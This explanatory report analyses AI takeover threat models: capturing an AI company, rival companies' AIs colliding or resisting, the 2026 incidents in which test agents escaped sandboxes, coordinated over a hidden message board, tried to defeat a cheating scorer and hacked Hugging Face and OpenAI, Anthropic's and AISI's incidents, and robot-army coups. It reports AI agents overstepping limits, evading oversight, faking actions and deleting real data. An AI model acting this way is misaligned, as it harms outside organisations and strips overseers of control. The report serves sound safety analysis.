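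Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI is exceptionally capable. If it is, it has an 80% chance of capturing the company and a 60% chance of being able to finish the takeover from there. If it isn't, those chances are 5% and 2%. Before anything has happened, the average chance that it could finish from there is 7.8%. The chance that it captures the company is 12.5%, and the chance that it captures the company and then takes over is 4.9%. If the company falls, the chance of takeover is therefore 39%, five times the 7.8% average.

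The AI would still need money, among other things. If it secretly ran the company, it could spend the company's income through managers who thought they were following a sensible plan, whereas an escaped copy would have to earn or steal money. Models were still poor at running a business in spring 2026. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 was given $5,000, four days and internet access, and told to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four attempts. This is some evidence that escaped copies of that generation would struggle to earn money, but very weak evidence about an AI capable enough to take control of the company that made it.

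A company's entire income is small compared with the economy the AI would have to dominate. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no company earns as much as 1% of world output, and no country earns more than a quarter. The same article reports a widespread belief that leading AI projects will be able to run millions of superintelligent systems within a decade. If so, a company's present income would be a poor measure of what it could do, though still a fair measure of how far it would have to grow.

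The AI would also have to keep its control secret for as long as people could reverse it. This is the company's main weakness as a target, because its data centres have known addresses and depend on outside electricity, and the government of the country they are in can send people to turn them off. Unless the AI can also run somewhere that people can't shut down, it could lose everything it has gained if it is discovered. The more it does with the company's computers, the more likely people are to notice and investigate, but working slowly to avoid notice would give rival companies time to catch up.

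Physical power is harder to get from inside a data centre. Kokotajlo expects bodies and infrastructure to become the main bottleneck on AI's influence once data centres contain artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. An AI that can design a factory, for example, still needs people or machines to build it. But Kokotajlo also expects the economy to transform rapidly and remove this bottleneck. Cotra thinks it plausible that a company with sole use of a huge superintelligent workforce could quickly develop weapons that threatened the American military.

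Whether one company is enough therefore depends heavily on when the AI takes control of it. If this happens while people still do nearly all physical work, the AI has a great deal of what Bales calls "power to", but must persuade, pay or deceive people to carry out every physical step. If it happens after robots run the factories and armed forces depend on the company's models, people will already have voluntarily done much of the remaining work a takeover requires.

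### Rival companies

The other obstacle is that several companies have models of roughly equal ability. The AI Futures Project, which also published the story of the scheming chief executive, helped with a scenario about this. In it, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has a one-month lead over two American competitors, and a Chinese company, DeepCent, is more than six months behind. OpenBrain's best AI, Agent-4, is misaligned and better than the best human experts at AI research and hacking. Because Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's security work, it can let Chinese hackers steal its weights. DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned and already makes most of that company's decisions, joins forces with Agent-4.

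Agent-4 still loses control of OpenBrain. A whistleblower publishes evidence against it, the two American competitors merge, and the US government has their AI, Elara-3, test Agent-4. The results are ambiguous, but the president orders every copy of Agent-4 shut down and transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to the merged company. Agent-4 then spreads its weights around the world. More than a dozen governments start to use it, and it gains control of many of their weapons. Even so, the two misaligned AIs put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%. They expect it to fall if they wait, because the United States has far more computing power to improve Elara-3. So they make a deal in which humans and Elara-3 keep the Earth and a quarter of outer space, and the misaligned AIs divide the rest.

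A story can't show what would really happen, and this one makes assumptions that favour humanity. Alignment is slightly easier than in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, and the American government is somewhat more competent. Its author also considers it plausible that the deal would break down and lead to a world war. The story is more useful for identifying what stopped Agent-4. The humans had Elara-3, an AI of similar ability, on their side, and the government could move computing power from one company to the other. Without Elara-3, the government would have had to choose between relying on an AI it distrusted and giving up its best AI while China kept going. OpenBrain would then have been much closer to a decisive target.

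A competitor's AI could also help with a takeover. In the fictional scenario, DeepCent is a commercial and political rival, but its AI helps Agent-4. Cotra argues that real companies are likely to train their systems in broadly similar ways, so if one company's methods produce a misaligned AI, another's may too, and that these AIs might cooperate against humans even if they have different goals.

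The number of rivals is therefore a misleading measure of safety. Suppose the captured company has three competitors, and each has a 50% chance of having an AI that would help people to resist. If those chances are independent, all three fail with probability 0.5³ = 12.5%. Now suppose each still has a 50% chance overall, but there is a 30% chance that a flaw in their shared training methods makes all three useless. If their other failures are independent, all three fail with probability 31.6%. Adding more competitors that use the same methods could never bring that below 30%, but adding one with very different methods might.

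To contain a captured company, rivals also need to be close behind it when it is captured. Cotra argues that a gap of a few months, which is harmless today, could leave every competitor's AI hopelessly outmatched once AI research accelerates. She considers trying to keep several companies level, but thinks this would conflict with preventing AI takeover. A tighter race leaves each company less time to align and control its own models, which makes it more likely that one of them will be captured.

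## What did the AI break-ins of 2026 show about one breach leading to another?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. About a week later, agents gained administrator control over some of OpenAI's research computers.

Most public information about the break-ins comes from two reports. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and, with extensive help from AI, analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI's technical report describes which systems the agents reached and how the company responded.

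### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task.

Tens of thousands of AI agents ran at once, each supposedly isolated from the others and without internet access. But they could all install software from the same internal store, and on 8 July some of them found they could leave messages for one another there. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

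Within hours, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce any flag without hacking anything. They did not submit these flags because they had read the research paper describing the test and believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check. METR believes OpenAI never ran one, in which case the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

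The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to find out how the scorer worked. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and found that 97 were seeking access to the scorer or information about it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

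### How far they got, and how it ended

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them to the message board. Early the next morning, the same agent made a Hugging Face server return private files. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on the company's live systems. The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%, and about 700 joined in all.

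OpenAI found that the agents went from one small part of Hugging Face's live system to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked computers) in less than 13 hours. The agents ran code on 41 of the units that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system.

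Sharing discoveries probably helped the agents a great deal. In an attack with four steps, for example, any one agent might have a 1% chance of finding a way through each step.

- An agent working alone completes the attack with probability 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million.
- If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one completes it is about 1 in 143,000.
- If the 700 share every success, each step needs only one of them to solve it, and the chance is (1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰)⁴ = 99.6%.

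The attack still needs every step to succeed, but with sharing, only one agent has to succeed at each step. The calculation exaggerates this benefit because it treats the agents as independent, while about 95% of the real attackers ran on the same model and probably had the same blind spots. The attackers also got in each other's way, and METR found it hard to tell how much of their coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

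At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI, still unaware that its agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI learned of their role a week after the event.

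There had been earlier signs. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a previous message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the software store and took it down. After discovering that agents had made themselves administrators of the store, engineers replaced it and let the tests resume on 7 July.

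### OpenAI's research computers

On 19 July, agents got much further into OpenAI's own systems in two separate runs. In one, they used a recently published flaw to take full control of a machine that the software store ran on, which let them move into connected machines. In the other, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store. They used these to make themselves administrators, then gained control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud. They obtained access tokens for the services that hold the company's secrets and manage its permissions, and may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

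An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the tests. On 20 July it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It rebuilt the compromised systems, and on 25 July it stopped running and training the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI found no effect on customer data.

### The Anthropic and British cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins by its Claude models, and a wider search later found a fourth. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left Claude connected. In each run, one copy of Claude worked alone.

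- In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data, and it deleted records.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.
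- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. One of them leaked a security company's credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into that company's live database.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident between 25 and 28 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in 10 of 122 test runs. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer into accepting it. AISI wrote in its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026),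 that the attempts failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

### What one breach opened

In these cases, AI agents entered the systems of at least five outside organisations: Hugging Face, the three in Anthropic's first report, and at least one in January. Including OpenAI, which was running some of the agents, the total is at least six. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also used a container belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal and a user's account at an unnamed storage service, but OpenAI found no sign that they had compromised either provider's own systems. The British case doesn't add to the total. The 15 systems that ran the malicious package could add several more organisations, although Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them.

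Inside an organisation, one breach led quickly to others. At Hugging Face, the 41 processing units were compromised largely because they shared a flaw, whereas administrator access was gained through a chain of breaches in which each set of credentials opened the next system. The same thing happened at OpenAI on 19 July.

Breaches spread much less between organisations. The agents had footholds at Modal and the storage service before they entered Hugging Face, and used them in the attack. Once inside, some agents looked for a connection from Hugging Face's network to the computers running their own test, and found none. A change they proposed to Hugging Face's private source code never reached the live product. In OpenAI's software store, they replaced a trusted program with a tampered one that other tests could have loaded, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. In the clearest jump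 between organisations, a package aimed at a fictional company gave Mythos 5 access to a real one that it had not known existed.

A simple model shows why this difference matters. If each organisation that falls gives the AI a way into R others on average, and R is below 1, a single breach leads on average to

1 ÷ (1 − R)

breaches in total, including the first. That is two if R is 0.5, and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the breaches can keep multiplying until the AI runs out of targets. These incidents are consistent with a low R between organisations, but there are few of them, and the agents had little reason to spread. They wanted a flag or a look at the scorer, and an agent that wanted to reach as many organisations as possible would have made more use of the credentials it stole.

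The internal research model scanned thousands of targets and got into one with basic, well-known techniques. This is a small example of an attacker choosing the weakest of many targets, and it supports the idea that a capable agent can usually find some organisation to break into. But the breach gave the model nothing like lasting power. The danger of a scenario where compromising any one of many systems is enough for takeover depends both on finding a vulnerable system and on gaining lasting power from it.

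### Whether any of the control lasted

None of the breaches gave an AI lasting control. The agents had access to Hugging Face's internal systems for less than three days, and OpenAI began to cut off their access to its own computers within about a day of the alert. Anthropic's runs each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

However, access did outlast the agents that first gained it. The agents that became administrators on 19 July did so with keys that other agents had left behind. OpenAI observes that they did not need to keep a hidden program running, because they could create new administrator credentials at will. Replacing the software store in early July had erased the agents' messages, but they had a new board within two days. The main model had gone through training during the weeks when agents were using an earlier board, and may have learned the habit then. If so, the behaviour would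 return whenever OpenAI ran the model, however often it cleaned its computers.

The victims also did not reliably notice the break-ins. Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out before OpenAI knew of the problem, as anyone relying on many separate institutions for protection would hope. But the two companies that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed their break-ins, and Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August at the earliest. An AI that needed to compromise many organisations might therefore compromise several before anyone responded.

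### A path to control of a company, or a badly run test

Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave the most alarming interpretation in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. Compared with that, she wrote, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", through control of the AI company itself.

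In Cotra's path to takeover, agents first set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside the company. They weaken its monitoring and draw newer, more capable models into the group. The company hands more and more of its work to these models, until the group controls the company's operations and the development of future AI. By then governments and armed forces may depend on the same systems, which would let the group seize power by force. Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step by about February 2027. She doesn't predict a takeover by that date, though some readers first thought she did.

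The 50% figure is an impression of how far the agents' behaviour had moved in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not a probability. The remaining steps may be different in kind, because the later ones depend on people continuing to hand over work and weapons to AIs. One reader of Cotra's post listed ways a takeover might happen, from advanced nanotechnology to a sudden robot coup, and thought most would not be available within six months.

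The 19 July episode fits the start of her path better than the Hugging Face attack does. Agents running on one model took over what agents running on another model had built, inside the company that made both models. But they seem to have found it by chance.

Sceptics think the agents were trying too hard to finish their assignments. Another reader suggested that messaging, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were simply useful ways to complete the task. METR's findings mostly support this account of the motive. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent faked entries by appearing to run one command while running another, but the fakes METR found were small tests. The agents developed the technique to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely reasoned about deceiving people.

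Some agents helped the others by ending their own runs early to give them information about the scorer, though they could gain nothing by doing so. But many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their own chances, and an OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain settings. Even so, the group kept pursuing a shared aim after individual runs ended, as a rogue deployment would need to do.

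In July Anthropic took a view close to the sceptics', judging its own incidents to be more a failure of the test set-up than of the models' alignment, because Claude had been told that everything was simulated. By September it had changed its mind. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence from the run separately, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged evidence that the systems were real only about 1% of the time. Stronger hints that the targets were real made Mythos 5 more likely to admit that it might do harm, but not significantly more likely to stop. It abandoned its original plan only when it received an explicit message that it was on the public internet. Anthropic now describes this as biased reasoning and recklessness, but says it found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination and no attempt to evade oversight.

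Poor security also explains only part of what happened. Weak isolation let OpenAI's agents out, but the agents still gained administrator access in under 13 hours at Hugging Face, a working company with its own defences. The agents' goals matter less here, because stolen credentials open the same systems whether an agent is pursuing a better score or power.

The test conditions limit how far the results apply elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. AISI had also deliberately given its agents internet access and, according to Pinsent Masons, had not told them what they were forbidden to do there. Anthropic found that the filters on its public models would have blocked its first three incidents. But one of its internal monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims to be in a simulation persuaded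 the monitor as well.

No agent in these cases is known to have tried to take power, so the cases provide little evidence about how well an agent that did try could hide. The agents at OpenAI left tens of thousands of messages where investigators could find them. METR's agreement with OpenAI left out the question of whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. METR's investigation did not cover the events of 19 July, the episode most relevant to capturing an AI company, so the public account of that episode comes from the company itself.

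## Would control of a military command system be enough?

Armed forces are an obvious candidate for a decisive target because they can overrule almost every other institution. A government that wants to shut down a captured AI company ultimately relies on people with weapons to enforce the order. If the AI directed the weapons, the government might be unable to enforce its orders.

A command system is the network of people and computers through which commanders learn what is happening, make plans and give orders. How much an AI would gain by capturing one depends on who or what receives the orders. Soldiers can question or refuse orders, whereas autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, might simply carry them out. The argument that military command is a decisive target therefore applies mostly to armies that rely on autonomous weapons instead of soldiers,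 and no country has such an army yet.

### The robot-army argument

Cotra argues on Planned Obsolescence that countries will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If drones could quickly hunt down anyone anywhere, for example, it might take drone police to stop them. Eventually every country's military would depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries.

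Whoever controlled the AI would then control the force. If one company supplied the AI for both the army and the police, and had trained it to obey the company's chief executive, Cotra thinks it would be like having foreign double agents run the entire government. Misaligned AI could produce the same result without a disloyal executive. If the systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both severely misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, as they do in *AI 2027*, and a foreign army that might have stopped a coup would instead help carry it out.

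In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, described what he calls the "sudden robot coup". The United States and China each build a vast robot army to compete with the other, and both are pleased with their progress until the robots turn on them. Greenblatt thinks this wouldn't require very superhuman AI, because the robots would already have the weapons and could coordinate extremely well.

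He thinks a reliable off switch would be awkward to build. It would have to work from a distance, so the robots must have no way to block the signal. It would also have to resist tampering by the AI it is meant to stop, which may be very clever.

Greenblatt adds that the coup might succeed even while the robot army looked weaker than the human one, partly because the AI could use cyberattacks to disrupt the human response. A simple model of combat shows how this could work. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed that, when every unit can fire at every enemy unit, a force's strength grows with the square of its size. Say that an AI controls a share f of a country's units, that all units are equally effective, and that the cyberattacks split the human units into m equal groups, which the AI can fight one at a time. The AI wins if

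f > 1 ÷ (1 + √m)

- If the human units all fight together, the AI needs more than 50% of the force.
- If they fight as four separate groups, it needs more than 33%.
- If they fight as nine, it needs more than 25%.

The model fits ships and aircraft in the open better than soldiers scattered through cities, and it leaves out surprise and reinforcements. Still, it suggests that a country could be in danger well before it had automated half its forces.

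In August 2026 Greenblatt described to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a version of AI takeover in which no AI begins with a plan to seize power. Training rewards AI systems for seeming to succeed, so they learn to cheat in ways people can't detect. Later, when they run a robot army and much of the economy, taking over becomes a reliable way to get a high score. One AI makes a move, and the others see that it is a good time to join in. An AI assigned to report such plots might raise the alarm, but people would then have to shut down the computers that everything depended on. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040, through any route, at around 35 or 40%.

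Patel accepted that this kind of cheating could be extremely destructive, but he wasn't convinced that it would end in takeover. He saw no reason for an AI trained to work for one company to join a "global communist uprising" with other companies' AIs. Greenblatt answered that different companies' models have partly shared origins, and that traits can pass from one generation of models to the next without anyone intending it. Google DeepMind had found that its models often expressed despair over their failures. It traced the problem to data used early in training, but removing every example that looked depressed did not fix it. This is decent evidence that a hidden flaw could persist inside one company, but much weaker evidence that rival companies' systems would act together.

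Patel also expected society to react long before a takeover, perhaps after an AI had killed a thousand people to raise a company's profits. Greenblatt thought it plausible that the American and Chinese governments would both know they hadn't fixed the problem but would carry on because they were racing each other.

In the story Greenblatt finds most plausible, AI systems behave well, cure diseases and quietly sabotage the research that would expose them, while people voluntarily give them industry and entire armies. The AI systems use force only if humans later become an obstacle. In this case they never have to break into the command system, so protecting it from intruders wouldn't help.

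### Steckler's objection

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argued against takeover stories of this kind, including Cotra's path from the Hugging Face attack to a seizure of power, Greenblatt's scenarios, and *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong that he regards as a summary of the field. Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, takes the recent break-ins seriously but doubts that they are early steps toward AI overthrowing governments by force.

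He begins with three conditions: AI would have to want hard power, it would have to be physically able to defeat or deter armed forces, and people would have to be careless enough to let it. It could then take over armed forces' existing weapons, build its own, or get leaders to order their forces to stand down, which would work only if the forces obeyed.

Taking over existing weapons would be difficult because they are numerous and widely dispersed, and people operate nearly all of them. The United States has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, in some 80 countries and territories. It has thousands of combat aircraft, hundreds of warships and millions of small arms, most of them under guard and disconnected from the internet. As one of hundreds of company commanders, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and other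 equipment. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

Pilots control most of the drones that the military describes as AI-enabled, and someone has to switch the drones on or load them onto a catapult. The drones also use narrow AI instead of general-purpose models. Before an AI could take over the force, the military would have to replace much of its equipment with technology that is still theoretical.

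Steckler expects any such replacement to be slow. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The system for commanding nuclear forces used 8-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, until 2019.

Steckler's evidence is strong against the idea that an AI could command the American military's forces today by capturing its computers, but it is weaker against a robot coup. An AI with its own army would need to destroy his helicopters or keep their crews from taking off at the right moment, but it wouldn't need to fly them.

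Crews also act on information that comes from computers. *The Real Danger Of AI* (Johnstone, 2026) quotes a September 2026 CNN story that an AI-assisted intelligence report had falsely claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American military planes were apparently already in the air, preparing to attack, when human intelligence caught the mistake. The AI did not control the planes, but its error sent them toward a target. A deliberate deception of this kind, however, would have lasted only until somebody checked, and ruling a country this way would mean deceiving a great many people for years.

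Steckler concedes that a superintelligence might overcome any one of the obstacles he describes, but he thinks the worst scenarios are improbable because it would have to overcome all of them. Like the earlier arguments that multiply the probabilities of separate stages, this one is weak because the obstacles may not be independent. A desperate war could remove several at once, since politicians would pay for robots, officers would stop objecting to them, and factories would expand to build them.

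MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* criticises optimists for looking for a plausible story in which things go well. It recommends starting from the world as it is and projecting forward without assuming convenient miracles. Steckler could fairly reply that he has done so, starting from decades of floppy disk use, while his opponents would start from January 2026.

### How automated American forces are now

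On 9 January the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, published a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. One of its projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Another, GenAI.mil, is to give the department's three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models at every level of secrecy. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

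The strategy tells staff to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment" and directs the department to buy only models whose makers permit any lawful use. On 27 February the department rejected Anthropic's conditions, which ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of US citizens, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). News of a new Autonomous Warfare Command came in April, and Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* takes it as a sign that autonomous weapons are now a permanent part of war.

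The clearest growth has been in software for information and planning. The Maven Smart System is an AI-enabled system for managing a battlefield.

- More than 100,000 personnel use it, a Pentagon official said in September, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. That is a little over 3% of the department's three million staff.
- It now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting too, as Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports.
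- In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.
- NATO announced in August that its own version had reached full operational capability, as Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) notes.

AI has also begun to do the work of military staff. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system had to draw up courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff offers its commander. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that during the 2026 war with Iran, technologists working beside US Transportation Command staff prototyped dozens of apps, some of them AI bots.

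Weapons have changed less. Some have long acted without human supervision, but within narrow limits. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* cites the Phalanx, a ship's gun that an operator can set to shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and missiles that find a radar by themselves after a pilot fires them. Neither weapon could hold a city, and robots that might are still at the demonstration stage. In May 2026 an American start-up called Foundation released a video of its humanlike robot loading a mortar. Duncan (2026), in *Killer robots are on the horizon*, observes that the robot moved gingerly.

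An AI that captured Maven today could mislead many officers but directly command very few weapons. Its power to mislead is hard to judge from the number of users, because a hundred thousand people might consult Maven and still make every important decision themselves, or a few dozen commanders might follow its advice without question. The public may also find it harder to judge that power in future. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that after the department renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, experts urged it to share the kind of information that the old office used to supply.

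Steckler and the people he criticises disagree mainly about how far automation will go. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez that militaries don't necessarily want to remove people from decisions, but that the competitive pressure of war pushes them to do so. He warns of a "battlefield singularity", in which fighting becomes too fast and complex for humans to follow. Kokotajlo likewise told Rodriguez he expects competition between the United States and China to override normal safety concerns.

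The same dispute exists about the wider economy. The essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that concern about safety could delay the use of advanced AI for decades, while the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects that prediction. The January strategy supports the second view, since it orders the military to treat delay as the greater danger, but the order doesn't by itself produce equipment such as robots. All of Steckler's examples of delay involve equipment, whereas most of the rapid change in 2026 has been in software that people could install on computers they already had.

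International rules may not slow things down much either. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Australia was not among them, according to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, and its position at the UN talks is close to that of the United States and Britain. NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and clear human responsibility, which is a weaker demand because a person can be responsible for an attack without having had time to understand it.

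### One command system or many

If command runs through many separate systems, an AI may have to capture several of them. The Department of War is moving towards fewer systems in some ways and more separate ones in others. Its AI chief said that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). But the department also wants small teams to compete instead of following a central plan, and it wants modular systems whose parts it can replace quickly.

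If a military force has five command systems, and an AI needs three of them and has an independent 20% chance of capturing each, its chance of capturing at least three is 5.8%. If the force merged all five into one equally secure system, the chance would be 20%. It would also be 20% if the five systems stayed separate but all ran on the same AI model, and that model had a 20% chance of being untrustworthy. Separate systems protect a force against intruders much better than they protect it against a flaw in something they all use.

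The strategy makes this kind of flaw more likely to spread. It calls for new models to be in use within 30 days of their public release and for rapid updates at every level of command. If a misaligned AI had corrupted its maker's next model, that model could reach the armed forces about a month after release, without the AI attacking any military computers. Testers would have very little time to find a loyalty that the AI had deliberately hidden. Modular systems would at least let the department remove a bad model quickly, if someone noticed the problem and had a trustworthy replacement.

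Civilian robots have a similar weakness. RAND, an American policy research organisation, warns that a single software update might put millions of them under a hostile AI's control. It thinks that the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce those risks if people applied them properly. It is most concerned about robots that combine artificial general intelligence with great mobility and skilful hands.

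Cotra is interested in two remedies. Governments could require AI companies to sell any model they use internally, so that no company had a private advantage over the state. They could also require companies to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop anyone from secretly training them otherwise. An outside party would have to verify both. Requiring companies to sell their models would do little about misalignment and might spread a misaligned model to more customers. Verified training would help more, if the verifiers could detect changes an AI made as well as changes a chief executive ordered.

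### Whether people could still resist

Human units could fight back, but only if they knew whom to fight and acted in time. In many coups, a small part of the army has taken power because the rest did nothing. An AI that controlled communications could help keep units inactive by sending reassuring messages or contradictory orders, or by withholding orders.

Winning a battle is also different from ruling a country. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed in the war on Iran despite help from AI. The comparison with an AI takeover is imperfect, since the United States was attacking a foreign state from outside and an AI would be acting from within. Still, a military with far more advanced technology could not gain control through destruction in this recent case.

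Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that today's AI combines impressive problem-solving with unexpected, basic failures of reasoning. If that pattern lasts, even a military AI that outperforms people on average would have blind spots, especially when it was new. Determined opponents could find and exploit them, and people resisting a robot army would have a strong motive to try.

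An AI that took over one country would still face the others, some of which have nuclear weapons. It might threaten them with its own nuclear arsenal, but using it would destroy what the AI wanted to govern. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggests that an AI would instead rule in secret through human puppets. It would have to adapt this method to each system of government, so doing this everywhere at once would be hard. Taking over one country first would also give other AIs time to take over others, which could leave the world divided among them.

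This obstacle mostly disappears if the foreign AIs cooperate, so whether one command system is enough may depend on how similar the great powers' military AIs are. Even if their governments are hostile to each other, two armies whose models share a flaw are closer to a single target than two armies whose models are very different.

### Weapons without people to maintain them

Robots need electricity, spare parts and repairs. If 5% of an army's working machines broke down each week and nobody fixed them, half would be out of action in about three months, and 93% within a year. An AI with an army like that could seize a capital but could not stay in power for long.

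An AI would therefore need what Greenblatt calls an independent industrial base. He is discussing an AI that kills most of humanity and then has to keep its own machines running, but a robot army that lost the cooperation of workers would have the same problem. The AI could use robots for this work, or loyal or enslaved people. According to the essay on robotic infrastructure, the robots would probably include humanoid ones, used to operate machinery designed for people rather than to fight. The essay also describes an AI-ruled country as most vulnerable to outside attack while it is building this base. Factories are large and hard to hide, and each one relies on many others for materials and parts.

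A patient AI could avoid depending on human workers by waiting until people had automated industry for their own reasons. Greenblatt gives several reasons why an AI might not wait: its developers might replace it with a model that had different goals, people might get better at catching it, or it might be impatient. An AI that tried to take over before industry was automated would still need millions of people to mine, drive, weld and repair for it, and they could resist by refusing to work.

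## What do coups show about seizing a state through a small part of it?

Small groups of soldiers have often taken over states whose armed forces vastly outnumbered them. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) quotes the strategist Edward Luttwak's definition of a coup as "the infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus". The plotters then use that segment to end the government's control of the rest.

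Coups are the clearest historical precedent for a takeover through a few decisive targets. Plotters who hold the presidential palace, the army headquarters and the main broadcaster don't have to capture the tax offices or the provincial garrisons, because officials and soldiers there usually keep working for whoever is in charge. But Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND, points out that a coup succeeds only if the rest of the government and the population quickly accept the new rulers. The palace is therefore decisive in a weaker sense, because holding it can make the remaining steps easy but doesn't overpower the rest of the state.

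### Why the rest of the state goes along

The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing power*, draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a record of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. As Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains, he considers a coup a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and has to guess what that will be. He rejects comparisons to a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins.

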